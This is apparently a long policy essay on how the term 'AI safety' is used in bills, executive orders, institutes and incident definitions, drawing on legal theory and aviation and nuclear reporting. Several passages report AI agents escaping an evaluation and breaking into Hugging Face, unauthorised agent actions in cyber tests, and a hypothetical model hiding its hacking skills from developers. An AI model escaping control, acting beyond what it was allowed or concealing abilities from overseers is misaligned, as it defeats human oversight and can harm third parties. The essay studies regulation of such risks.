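| DHS bill, July 2026 | Officials consider a system capable of "catastrophic harm" | Order a shutdown |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | Apparently an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Suspend development or deployment |
| MONITOR Act | A developer wants to release an advanced model | Refuse approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft | A model poses "a serious and immediate danger", or seems unacceptably dangerous before release | Order a halt, or block the release |

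The DHS bill's trigger is the broadest of these in one respect, because it depends on what a system could do. Officials could consider a model capable of catastrophic harm even if its developer has excellent safeguards and no record of accidents. Most frontier models that are good at finding weaknesses in software might qualify.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would allow a model's development or deployment to be suspended over an imminent catastrophic risk, according to FAI, an American think tank. This trigger is less strict than it sounds, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is already only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. That chance can be present for years. Read literally, the definition would cover a model that had a material chance of causing a disaster at some point, even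 if nobody expected one soon. An official would probably read it more narrowly, and a company facing suspension would certainly ask a court to do so.

Jacobs says the SAFE AI Act's emergency power is reserved for "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). The phrase doesn't specify a number of casualties, so officials have more freedom to act early, but developers are less certain when to expect intervention. It could cover a model that was about to injure people or one that was escaping its developer's control.

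The MONITOR Act avoids much of this difficulty because its trigger is the release of a model, so officials don't have to show that anything has gone wrong. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three December proposals and sets no binding federal safety standards. Both bills would rely on independent organisations to evaluate models. The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally.

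The draft also goes furthest towards existential safety. It would let the government limit how quickly a developer's models become more capable and require specified levels of human oversight. According to Hashim and colleagues, officials could in effect ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors without people. The concern is that people could lose control of the whole process, a much larger danger than any one accident. Most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start, but the emergency power would be available almost immediately.

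None of the December proposals would override stronger state laws, so California could widen its definition of a critical safety incident even if Congress passed one of them. In July, by contrast, the FRONTIER Act would have taken precedence over new state laws on incident reporting, according to FAI.

The break-in at Hugging Face fits poorly into any system based on approval before release, because OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal evaluation, when nobody had asked to release them. A government that required more tests would also have to ensure that the tests were secure. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators might notice a weak test environment, since they would work inside the company. The draft would also hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people or companies. That rule fits the break-in better than any of California's four clauses, because it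 is based on what the agents did to Hugging Face rather than on a count of casualties.

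## What the ambiguity does to regulation and public debate

Some critics think the ambiguity of "safety" lets talk of extinction crowd out present harms, and others think it has made the word politically toxic or lowered the standards for military equipment. Defenders reply that a word with several meanings helps people with different worries campaign together. It is easy to show that people use the word differently, but much harder to show any of these effects, because that requires evidence that a law, a budget or an opinion would otherwise have been different.

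### An executive order with eight principles

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 promised "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. The official text, Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), separates safety from other concerns more clearly than Wang's broad reading suggests. Only the first of its eight guiding principles says that AI must be "safe and secure". That principle covers testing and national security dangers, such as those involving biotechnology and cyberattacks. The third principle covers workers, the fourth covers civil rights and the sixth covers privacy.

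The order defines 33 terms but not "safety", which it uses in more than one sense. For example, its passage on workers warns against new "health and safety risks", using the word in the engineers' sense.

Of the order's definitions, *dual-use foundation model* mattered most to AI companies. It covered any large, general-purpose model that was very good at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to be. The order gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, carrying out powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

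The order told the Commerce Department to require developers of these models to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and their test results. Until officials set other criteria, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Until official testing guidance was available, developers had to include the results of any tests they had run on bioweapons, software vulnerabilities or self-replication. A small company that sold hiring software had no such duty. The order's broad title therefore did little to make the main requirement unclear, although the order's definition of "red-teaming", a search for a system's flaws, listed discriminatory outputs alongside misuse.

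President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. A second order, published in the Federal Register (2025) later that month, had officials review everything agencies had done under the revoked order. The revocation removed the basis for the reporting duties on bioweapons and loss of control, and it removed the passages on civil rights at the same time.

Trump revoked Biden's AI order along with many of his predecessor's other orders. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* cites the revocation as section 2(ggg) of Trump's order, which would make Biden's AI order the 59th item on the list if the lettering has no gaps. An AI order that dealt only with bioweapons might well have been revoked too. The civil rights passages may therefore not have been the reason the rest of the order was revoked, even though Krueger says the Trump administration associated "AI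 safety" with "wokeness".

### Britain's unused powers

In its 2024 election manifesto, Britain's Labour Party promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". It won the election and made a similar commitment in that year's King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for legislation. Rough reports that the government had not introduced such a law by October 2026. It had instead taken powers under the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to make regulations on AI safety, particularly on harms from illegal AI-generated content, but had not used them.

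A rule against software that produces sexual images of children could prevent serious harm, but it would do nothing about a model that escapes from its developer. Because both problems count as "AI safety", a government that passed only this rule could truthfully say it had legislated on AI safety, even if it had not kept its promise about the most powerful models.

Nothing in Rough's account suggests that confusion over the word "safety" is why the frontier law hasn't appeared. Governments also put off difficult bills that have clear names. In this case, it can't explain much of the delay, because Labour was clear about which companies it promised to regulate.

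In the meantime, Britain has relied on international summits and an institute that tests models. After the break-in at Hugging Face, the government announced an "agentic AI incident response capability", which Computer Weekly compared to first responders for cyberattacks. This capability may help the victims of the next escape, but it doesn't require developers to prevent one.

### Two institutes lose the word "safety"

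Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes with broad mandates in November 2023. Albergotti described the American institute's mandate as ranging from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills. The British institute's mandate covered discrimination as well as dangerous capabilities.

At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, JD Vance, the US vice president, said he was "not here this morning to talk about AI safety" but about "AI opportunity", according to The Journal. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he added. Vance didn't specify which kind of safety he meant. Taken literally, his remarks dismiss crash tests for driverless cars along with worries about bias and extinction, though he almost certainly didn't intend that.

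In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and that a new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. In June 2025, the US Commerce Department turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and asked it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

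The British institute mainly lost its work on social harms. It still tests new models before and after release, and in August 2026 it reported the 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents in cyber tests. Research on loss of control therefore continued under a name that suggests protection from hackers. The change hurt people who had wanted "safety" to cover discrimination more than it hurt people worried about extinction.

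A Politico headline at the time described Britain as dancing to Vance's tune. Ministers had probably made the decision before he spoke, since three days is very little time to reorganise an institute, although they may already have been thinking of the new US administration. They could also have dropped bias from the institute's scope without changing its name. Still, the renaming is better evidence than the executive order that the breadth of "safety" has consequences, because the government announced the new name and the narrower scope together.

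### Safety cases and military equipment

Vance also told the Paris summit that the AI future would depend on building things, including reliable power plants. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, reply that power plants are reliable because of safety engineering. They partly blame Vance's mistake on AI researchers who used "safety" for alignment and hypothetical capabilities. In their view, this detached the word from the discipline that keeps critical equipment working and made it easy to dismiss.

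Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, call this "safety revisionism" and argue that it weakens *risk thresholds*, the levels of risk above which someone must act. They draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who developed ways of analysing the risks of nuclear power. Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should measure a risk and society should decide whether to accept it. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about 1 in 10,000 for a person's yearly risk of death, the same figure that Britain's workplace safety regulator uses for members of the public. Nobody has agreed on a figure for AI, and Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies have set their own standards instead.

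Several established safety terms have changed meaning in AI policy. For example, a safety case traditionally argues that a system meets a target, which comes from an earlier decision about how much risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind's safety framework instead refers to a target "set based on a safety case", which makes it harder to keep the people who choose the standard separate from the people who have to meet it.

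Some AI developers and researchers have proposed safety cases for claims such as "a model won't cause large-scale catastrophe", without giving a probability or defining a catastrophe. By comparison, even the lowest safety integrity level in engineering requires a relief valve to fail no more than one time in ten when needed. "Red-teaming" has also changed meaning. In cybersecurity it means staging an attack to see whether an organisation notices and responds, but in AI it usually means trying to get harmful answers out of a model.

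These differences in meaning could mislead a buyer. Suppose an officer is considering software that picks out targets in drone footage, and the supplier says that the underlying model has a safety case and that experts have red-teamed it. A military engineer would expect a safety case to contain evidence about this software's errors in the conditions where soldiers will use it. The supplier may mean only that the model refuses to explain how to make nerve gas. The officer could then approve software that nobody has tested for that use.

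Khlaaf and Myers West have less evidence that this has happened. The US Department of Defense set up Task Force Lima to work out how to evaluate general-purpose models, and they criticise it for testing broad capabilities instead of using established military methods. The department then replaced it with a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". They also describe how the Israeli army used general-purpose models to transcribe and translate intercepted conversations in Gaza, although such models make many mistakes in Arabic. Another Israeli program used phone signals to estimate how many civilians were in an area, without allowing for switched-off phones or children without phones.

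These are serious failures by the older standards of safety engineering. But an army that wants targets quickly has a motive to skip tests however it defines "safety", and errors in counting civilians by their phones have no obvious connection with theories of alignment. Khlaaf and Myers West don't identify a weapons programme that relaxed a numerical threshold, or an official who accepted a developer's safety case in place of a military one. Either would be much stronger evidence that the new vocabulary caused these failures.

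They also dismiss the autonomy of general-purpose models as speculative, a position that is harder to defend now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face. An army that gave such agents access to its networks would need to test for escapes as well as ordinary errors.

### What counts as existential

People have argued publicly over the word "existential" as well as "safety". Kamala Harris asked her question about deepfake photographs in a speech at the US embassy in London on 1 November 2023, the day before she joined Britain's AI safety summit. According to the White House transcript, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she began with cyberattacks and AI-designed bioweapons, and explained that people call these threats existential because they could endanger humanity's existence.

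Besides the deepfakes, Harris listed three harms that "to many people, also feel existential": an older man losing his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, a young father going to prison because of biased facial recognition, and a democracy suffering because its citizens can't tell fact from fiction. Harris concluded that a definition of AI safety must cover "the full spectrum of AI risk".

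This argument relies on using "existential" for both human extinction and the ruin of the life the father had. Someone can agree that prison ruined his life and still think that extinction calls for different precautions. But Harris's conclusion doesn't need the comparison, because governments should prevent wrongful imprisonment whether or not it is existential.

Only some of Harris's examples fit the older definitions of safety. Losing healthcare can damage health, and an abusive partner may be physically dangerous, but wrongful imprisonment is mainly a violation of rights, and disinformation mainly damages institutions. Harris was openly proposing a broader definition, so a careful listener had no reason to be confused about what it covered.

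Harris also announced that ten philanthropies had promised an initial $200 million for work that included protecting workers' rights and preventing discrimination. This is weak evidence against the idea that the summit's attention to extinction left no money for social harms, though the philanthropies may have planned to spend it regardless of the summit.

### Who changed the meaning

Four months later, people were accusing each other of changing the meaning of "AI safety". A panel discussion at a committee that advises the White House on AI prompted Albergotti's article in Semafor. Yudkowsky wanted one name for "having AIs not kill everyone" and another for making sure banks' AI systems lend fairly. He guessed that researchers who study bias were broadening the term to stop efforts to prevent extinction. Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, called the broad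 use a "purposeful confusion of terms" that benefited people preoccupied with diversity.

Alondra Nelson, by contrast, said that academics and technology companies' trust and safety teams had always defined safety broadly, and that Britain's new institute was trying to narrow the definition to technical problems with future systems. She cited Harris's speech as proof that American policy had kept the broad meaning.

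Journalists disagreed about the term's history as well. Albergotti wrote that for most of the previous decade, only a small group of people who worried about catastrophe had used it. ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*, a 2023 guide to the factions in AI, says the term used to refer to practical problems, such as preventing self-driving cars from crashing. Each account is probably true of some people who used the term. The accusations about motives are weaker, because Yudkowsky offered only a guess and Solana cited no evidence of a deliberate plan.

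Albergotti's article also reported a fear that conservatives would come to equate AI safety with "woke AI". Vance's speech and the institutes' new names came within the next 15 months, so the fear looks justified. But these events don't show that a narrower term would have fared better under an administration that disliked most AI regulation.

Some of the confusion comes from divisions between groups more than from the word "safety". Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) finds deeply divided groups behind almost every public statement about AI. The forum post *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public* explains that three factions, which it calls doomers, realists and boosters, are harder to follow than two because on most important questions two of them side against the third.

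| Allies | What they agree on | What they hold against the third side |
|---|---|---|
| Doomers and realists | AI poses serious risks | Boosters play the risks down |
| Realists and boosters | Extinction shouldn't be a big worry now | Doomers keep steering the discussion towards it |
| Boosters and doomers | AI is advancing extremely fast | Realists refuse to admit it |

A realist and a booster may both dismiss the risk of extinction, but the realist may want strict rules for products already on sale, while the booster wants hardly any. A politician who hears them agree about extinction might assume that they want the same law, and clearer definitions of "safety" wouldn't prevent that mistake.

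### How far apart the researchers are

Roytburg and Miller's December 2025 study of co-authors measured one kind of division directly. They searched 102,329 conference papers for 114 keywords about safety and 102 about ethics, then used a language model to remove papers that weren't about either subject.

Their main result is that 83.1% of the links between co-authors stay within one community. Only about half would if the safety and ethics researchers had chosen partners at random.

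However, the figure may exaggerate the split. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' links and 68.2% of ethics researchers' links stay within their own group. At those rates, for every 100 links between the groups, there are about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, so 83.1% of all links are within a group. This leaves no links for authors who work on both subjects, although they make up 51% of the people in the network. The calculation probably either excludes them or assigns each to one side, and both methods would hide many of the connections between the fields.

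Roytburg and Miller also warn that these connections are fragile because they depend on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two communities. But when Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics", the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration has nothing to do with the divide. The distance between researchers is better evidence of a separation, though a modest one. A safety researcher and an ethics researcher are within five co-authorship steps of each other in only 16.9% of pairs, compared with an expected 21.5%.

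The study can tell the two communities apart only because they mostly use different vocabularies, and each community already has its own name, so it doesn't show that an ambiguous word divided the researchers. Roytburg and Miller believe the split has spread to policy, and they contrast international safety reports that barely cover bias with a UNESCO recommendation on ethics that leaves out catastrophe. They may be right, but these documents could also differ because they were commissioned to cover different subjects.

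### Whether stories about extinction distract people

Many people say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a Nature editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a UK House of Lords committee also warned that exaggerated fears for humanity's existence must not distract policymakers, although it didn't rule out catastrophe.

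Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the online experiments that found no such distraction among the public, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 10,800 people for three studies between February and June 2024, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Three groups each read five headlines on a single theme, with short introductions, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results.

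Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how serious they would be. The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

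| Rating of present harms | Study | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

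The p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they tested many hypotheses, which makes some false positives likely. Six of the seven estimates are positive, though only one is clearly distinguishable from zero.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the second study, whose p-value is just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Alone, it would be some evidence of distraction, but the effect disappeared in the third study, which was larger and had each participant rate every statement rather than one from each category. The experiments are therefore good evidence against the claim that reading about extinction makes people care less about bias or job losses.

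Many critics worry about what institutions do, which the experiments don't test. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, political agendas and regulators' attention. It cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

In another version of the argument, talk of extinction makes AI sound powerful, which attracts investment and leads to more harmful products. Swoboda and colleagues think a simpler sequence is possible, in which ChatGPT excited investors and the resulting rush to build more powerful systems made other people worry about extinction. They accept that technology executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves could distract lawmakers from present harms, but executives can do that without mentioning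 extinction.

### What the public thinks "AI safety" means

Surveys could show whether the ambiguity confuses the public, but none seems to have asked people what "AI safety" means. The closest, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), asks how far testing can eliminate flaws in an AI system and prevent hacking, harmful use, false statements and unexpected outcomes. The researchers chose to group these questions under the heading "AI safety testing", so the answers don't show what participants themselves would take "AI safety" to mean.

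Even specialists don't share a vocabulary. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 78% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, one of the main arguments for taking those risks seriously. Asked about the biggest misconception, one expert complained that people think of rogue AI when they should think of slow damage to society. Another said the most pressing risk was corporations using AI unethically.

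Without a survey of what the public means by "AI safety", polls on regulation are hard to interpret. If most voters support "AI safety laws", a legislator can't tell whether they want age checks on chatbots, limits on frontier models or both. A pollster could find out fairly cheaply by asking people to describe an AI safety problem in their own words before offering them any options.

### A coalition in the Senate

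People who defend the shared word can point to a letter that 20 organisations and five individuals sent to the leaders of the US Senate on 16 September 2026. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group that signed it, published the text. The other signatories included Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of technology; Consumer Reports, which tests household products; and the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which both work on existential risk.

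They asked that any federal law require the government, not AI companies, to set binding safety standards for advanced AI, make independent evaluations compulsory, and leave states free to pass stronger laws. In the letter, they describe the risks of the most advanced systems as catastrophic and "plausibly existential". They also accuse companies of "releasing products that endanger users", a complaint that a consumer group could make about an ordinary household product.

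The letter shows that people with different ideas of safety can agree on a detailed political demand. This fits Wang's argument that a loosely shared concept helps different communities work together. It also weakens the claim that preventing extinction and reducing present harms are rival causes, because the organisations that signed the letter endorsed both.

It is less clear that the word "safety" united the signatories. They gave other reasons, including that summer's escapes by AI agents, reports from whistleblowers and a general distrust of companies that write their own rules. A child-safety group and an existential-risk group could both want independent audits even if they had no word in common. Most of the signatories would probably still have agreed with a letter that asked for "binding standards for advanced AI" and left out "safety".

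The coalition also had to set priorities. Its three demands mostly concern frontier models, while "additional child chatbot safety requirements" appear near the end, in a list of other measures that deserve attention. Child-safety groups may have considered this a fair exchange, since independent evaluators could also check how a model talks to children. But the standards might just as well cover only bioweapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and those groups would then have helped pass a safety law that did little for children.

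Because of the demand about state laws, a child-safety group would lose less if Congress regulated only frontier models. The group could still ask California or New York for a law on chatbots, and the existential-risk groups would have no reason to oppose it.

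## Whether legal definitions can keep the senses apart

Campaigners can all use the word "safety" without agreeing on what it means, but a judge applying a statute has to decide on a meaning. Suppose a legislature passed a one-sentence law: "Nobody may release an unsafe AI system." The law is ambiguous, because "unsafe" could refer to the risk of physical injury or the risk of human extinction. It is also vague, because there is no agreed level of risk at which a system becomes unsafe in either sense.

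Courts deal with ambiguity and vagueness differently. As Solum explains in *The Interpretation-Construction Distinction* (2010), context usually shows which meaning of an ambiguous word applies. But if a vague word leaves a borderline case, someone has to draw a line. Solum calls searching for a text's meaning *interpretation* and deciding its legal effect *construction*.

A judge would take the one-sentence law to mean physical safety if it were part of a code on factory machinery, while the same wording in a chapter on frontier models would suggest safety from catastrophe. In either case, the judge would still have to decide how much risk was too much.

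Context doesn't always resolve ambiguity. Solum accepts that lawmakers may sometimes be ambiguous on purpose, which leaves no correct meaning for a court to find. This could easily happen with "AI safety", because a term that unites a coalition can also help a bill win a majority.

### Naming the harm

A drafter can avoid the ambiguity by naming the harm. One way to test a definition is to replace "safety" with the letter X and see whether the meaning is still clear. If California's SB 53 required developers to report a "critical X incident", their duties would be the same, because the definition refers to deaths, injuries, stolen weights and deceived developers. The definition of systemic risk in Article 3 of the EU's AI Act is less clear. It lists "safety" separately from public health and public security among the protected interests, so a reader would have to guess what X added. This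 matters little, because the list is broad enough to include both senses of safety anyway.

SB 53 is still vague, because it requires a risk to be "material" and doesn't define "loss of control". But vagueness can be useful. In *Bryan Garner on Words*, the legal writer Bryan Garner calls ambiguity "a linguistic disease" in legal drafting, but thinks vague words such as "prompt" often give a rule helpful breadth.

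The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* (2002) contrasts a speed limit, which is fairly precise, with a ban on careless driving, which covers behaviour that nobody can measure on a single scale. For worn tyres, lawmakers usually set a minimum tread depth or rely on the general rule against carelessness, rather than ban "bald" tyres. Like traffic law, SB 53 combines a fairly precise threshold, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, with a vague term, "material".

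A legislature could replace "material" with a probability, as Britain's workplace safety regulator does for the yearly risk of death. This would make the law precise but not much easier to apply, because nobody can measure the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe as confidently as an inspector can measure the tread on a tyre. Two experts could accept a limit of 1 in 10,000 and still disagree about whether a model exceeded it.

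### Vehicles in the park

The philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that every general rule will eventually fail to settle some case. *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law*, discusses a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The ban clearly applies to a car, a bus or a motorcycle, but it may or may not apply to a child's electric toy car. Hart called this feature of rules *open texture*.

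Hart gave two connected reasons for it: lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, and so they haven't decided what they want in the cases they failed to foresee. When they banned vehicles from the park, they chose quiet over the convenience of drivers, but they never chose between quiet and children's fun. Someone has to make that choice to decide whether the ban covers the toy car, and looking up "vehicle" in a dictionary won't help.

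A drafter could define a vehicle in advance as anything with wheels and a motor. Hart objected that such a definition decides future cases "in the dark". California had a similar problem with its clause on loss of control, which applies only if someone is injured. Lawmakers chose that condition before anyone had seen an escape like the break-in at Hugging Face, which fell outside the clause because nobody is known to have been injured.

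The legal philosopher Lon Fuller doubted that the ordinary meaning of a word could settle even seemingly clear cases. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts his example of a group of patriots who want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. A truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller held that nobody could know whether a ban on vehicles in the park covered this one without considering the ban's purpose.

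The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an English case from 1951 in which a law's purpose affected what counted as a vehicle. Lawrence Burr had fitted iron wheels to a chicken coop and pulled it along a road behind a tractor, although the law required vehicles to have pneumatic tyres. Magistrates acquitted him, apparently because they didn't consider the coop a vehicle. The appeal court disagreed, because one aim of the law was to protect road surfaces, which iron wheels can damage. Whether the coop counted as a vehicle under a vehicle tax would have been a different question.

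"Loss of control" could likewise mean different things in different rules. A broad reading makes sense for a duty to report, because an unnecessary report does fairly little harm, but a narrower one makes sense for a power to shut a model down, because a mistake could cut off software that hospitals depend on. Hart criticised the wish to give a word the same meaning in every rule of a legal system, an ideal jurists call the "heaven of concepts". For the same reason, a single definition of "AI safety" for all laws would probably be a mistake, even if everyone could agree on one.

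According to *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language*, Hart argued for leaving officials some discretion mainly on policy grounds, not on the nature of language. If so, better drafting wouldn't answer his argument, because he thought officials should decide some questions only when they arise.

### What a definition has to settle

A definition of an AI incident needs to settle five matters:

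- Whom or what does the law protect? SB 53 counts deaths, serious injuries and property damage. The OECD also counts violations of rights and harm to communities.
- How severe must the harm be? The EU requires "serious harm" to health, while SB 53 gives a number of casualties for catastrophic risk.
- How must the AI system have caused it? The EU includes harm to which a system leads "indirectly". SB 53 lists three routes to a catastrophe.
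- Which systems does the law cover? The EU's definition of a serious incident applies to any AI system, and California's applies only to frontier models.
- Must the harm already have happened?

The word "safety" does not settle any of these questions. If a drafter leaves one unanswered, it falls to a judge or, more often, to the company that has to decide whether to file a report.

SB 53 contains some useful tests of a good definition. When California's Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions of frontier models and their developers, Section 22757.14 (reproduced in AGORA) requires it to consider whether companies can tell, before they train or release a model, that the law will cover them. The department must also consider how simple this is to determine and whether outsiders can check the answer.

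The definition of a "large frontier developer" does well on all three tests. It depends on whether a company and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, which outsiders can check if the company publishes its accounts. The threshold of 10^26 operations for a frontier model does slightly worse. A company plans its training in advance, but later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a model can cross the threshold after its release. Outsiders may also struggle to check the figure, because developers don't have to publish the computing power used to train a new model. The EU's criterion of "high-impact capabilities" is harder still to apply in advance, because it compares a model with the most advanced ones, and a developer can't know what its competitors will have built by the time training ends.

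California's officials don't have to apply these criteria to "critical safety incident", and the term would only partly meet them. Journalists and coroners can count deaths without the developer's help, but the phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk" is neither simple nor easy for outsiders to check, because the evidence will mostly come from the developer's own tests.

A general difficulty with existential safety is that the early signs of a loss of control may appear only inside the company, whereas injuries usually leave evidence outside it. If a law applies only once everyone can verify the facts, regulators will learn about such signs late. Requiring early warnings means trusting the developer's judgement or sending in inspectors.

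### Near misses in aviation and nuclear power

Aviation regulators have long collected reports of events that hurt nobody. *Definition of Aircraft Accident and Serious Incident* (2004), from Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, counts an event in the operation of an aircraft as an accident if someone dies or is seriously injured, or if the aircraft suffers major damage or goes missing. Its definition of "serious injury" includes any broken bone except a simple fracture of a finger, toe or nose, and any hospital stay of more than 48 hours that begins within a week of the injury.

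In aviation, a *serious incident* is an event whose circumstances show that an accident was highly probable. SKYbrary's *Reportable Incidents* (2026) cites Annex 13 to the international convention on civil aviation for the principle that an accident and a serious incident differ "only in the result". Investigators can therefore learn much the same lesson from two airliners that miss each other by luck as from two that collide.

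"Highly probable" is vague, so investigators use a procedure to decide whether an incident was serious. The AAIA, Hong Kong's air accident investigator, first considers whether the event could credibly have become an accident. It then examines the defences that had not failed, such as the crew's training, air traffic control and cockpit alerts. It classes the event as an ordinary incident if several more defences would have had to fail at once, and as a serious one if few or none remained or only luck prevented an accident.

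Nuclear regulators put harm and near misses on a single scale. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009) describes seven levels, each about ten times as severe as the one below. Levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Chernobyl was rated level 7 and Three Mile Island level 5, while a single death from radiation is rated level 4. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents, and an event that only weakens a plant's defences can't be rated above level 3.

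The scale also separates two kinds of safety within the same building. If a worker at a nuclear plant dies in a fall, the scale doesn't cover the death, because it has nothing to do with radiation. The death is a matter of industrial safety, which doesn't make it less important.

Officials judge the largest accidents by how much radioactive material escaped, not by how much radiation people received. The IAEA explains that a successful evacuation can keep doses low even after a grave failure. By the same reasoning, an AI model's escape can be serious even if engineers contain it before it hurts anyone.

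The OECD has adapted the distinction between harm and near misses for AI. It counts near misses as "AI hazards" and reserves "AI incident" for actual harm. The most severe category is an "AI disaster", which disrupts a community and may exceed its ability to cope. According to *Name it to tame it*, these definitions followed more than 18 months of deliberation. They make clear whether harm has happened, but the OECD leaves each country to decide what makes an incident "serious".

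AI regulators could copy the aviation procedure fairly directly, without waiting for someone to be injured. After the break-in at Hugging Face, they could have examined which defences remained to stop OpenAI's agents from doing something worse, such as attacking a hospital.

Counting defences would be harder for AI, however. A pilot's training and a cockpit alarm usually fail for different reasons, but a model that conceals its abilities might defeat tests, monitoring and its developers' judgement at once. Nuclear officials can raise a rating by one level when several defences share a weakness. AI regulators would need a similar rule, perhaps a stronger one.

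Other features of these schemes don't transfer to AI. Nuclear officials convert releases of different materials into equivalent amounts of iodine-131, but no comparable unit exists for how far a model has escaped control. The aviation rules apply from the time someone boards the aircraft to fly until everyone has left, but a model can cause harm during training, before anyone uses it. The nuclear scale also excludes malicious acts, and the aviation definition of an accident excludes injuries inflicted by other people. An AI law can't exclude deliberate harm in this way, since deliberate misuse is one of the main routes to catastrophe.

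Aviation also keeps accident investigation separate from blame. The Civil Aviation Authority of Sri Lanka's *Aircraft Accident and Incidents* explains that identifying an accident's causes doesn't establish fault or legal liability. SB 53 partly follows this approach by exempting incident reports from California's public records law. A developer may be more willing to describe an embarrassing failure if the report won't immediately become public.

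### Five events under three definitions

The table applies the EU's definition of a serious incident, California's definition of a critical safety incident and the OECD's two main terms to the same events.

| Event | EU | California | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot arm breaks a worker's wrist | Yes, if the harm is serious | Only if someone lost control of a frontier model | AI incident |
| A bank's AI refuses a loan because of the applicant's ethnicity | Yes, if this breaches EU law on fundamental rights | No | AI incident |
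| A user self-harms after conversations with a chatbot | Yes, if the chatbot led to serious harm | Probably not | AI incident, if the chatbot led to the harm |
| A frontier model hides its hacking skills from its developer, and nobody is hurt | No | Only if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and the exception for tests doesn't apply | AI hazard, if it could plausibly lead to harm |
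| A frontier model gives expert help with a biological weapon, but police seize it before anyone is hurt | Probably not | Probably not | AI hazard, probably a serious one |

The OECD's terms can cover every row, which makes them useful for a database, but they would be too broad as a trigger for compulsory reports. The OECD counts copyright violations during training and damage to an organisation's reputation as incidents, and many software errors could plausibly lead to some harm.

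The EU's definition of a "serious incident" in *Article 3* requires harm to health or property to be serious, but it covers any breach of obligations meant to protect fundamental rights. Read literally, it includes a single discriminatory loan refusal but not an accident that leaves a worker with a bruise. The OECD's definition of a serious AI incident avoids this by requiring the violation or breach to be serious as well.

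Whether California's SB 53 covers self-harm depends on how courts interpret the phrase "loss of control." If a developer trained a frontier model never to encourage self-harm and the model did so anyway, a lawyer could argue that the developer had lost control of the model and that this caused bodily injury. The legislature probably had escaped AI agents in mind. But if a court accepted the argument, SB 53 would cover a large class of consumer harms, and its definition would no longer separate physical and health safety from existential safety.

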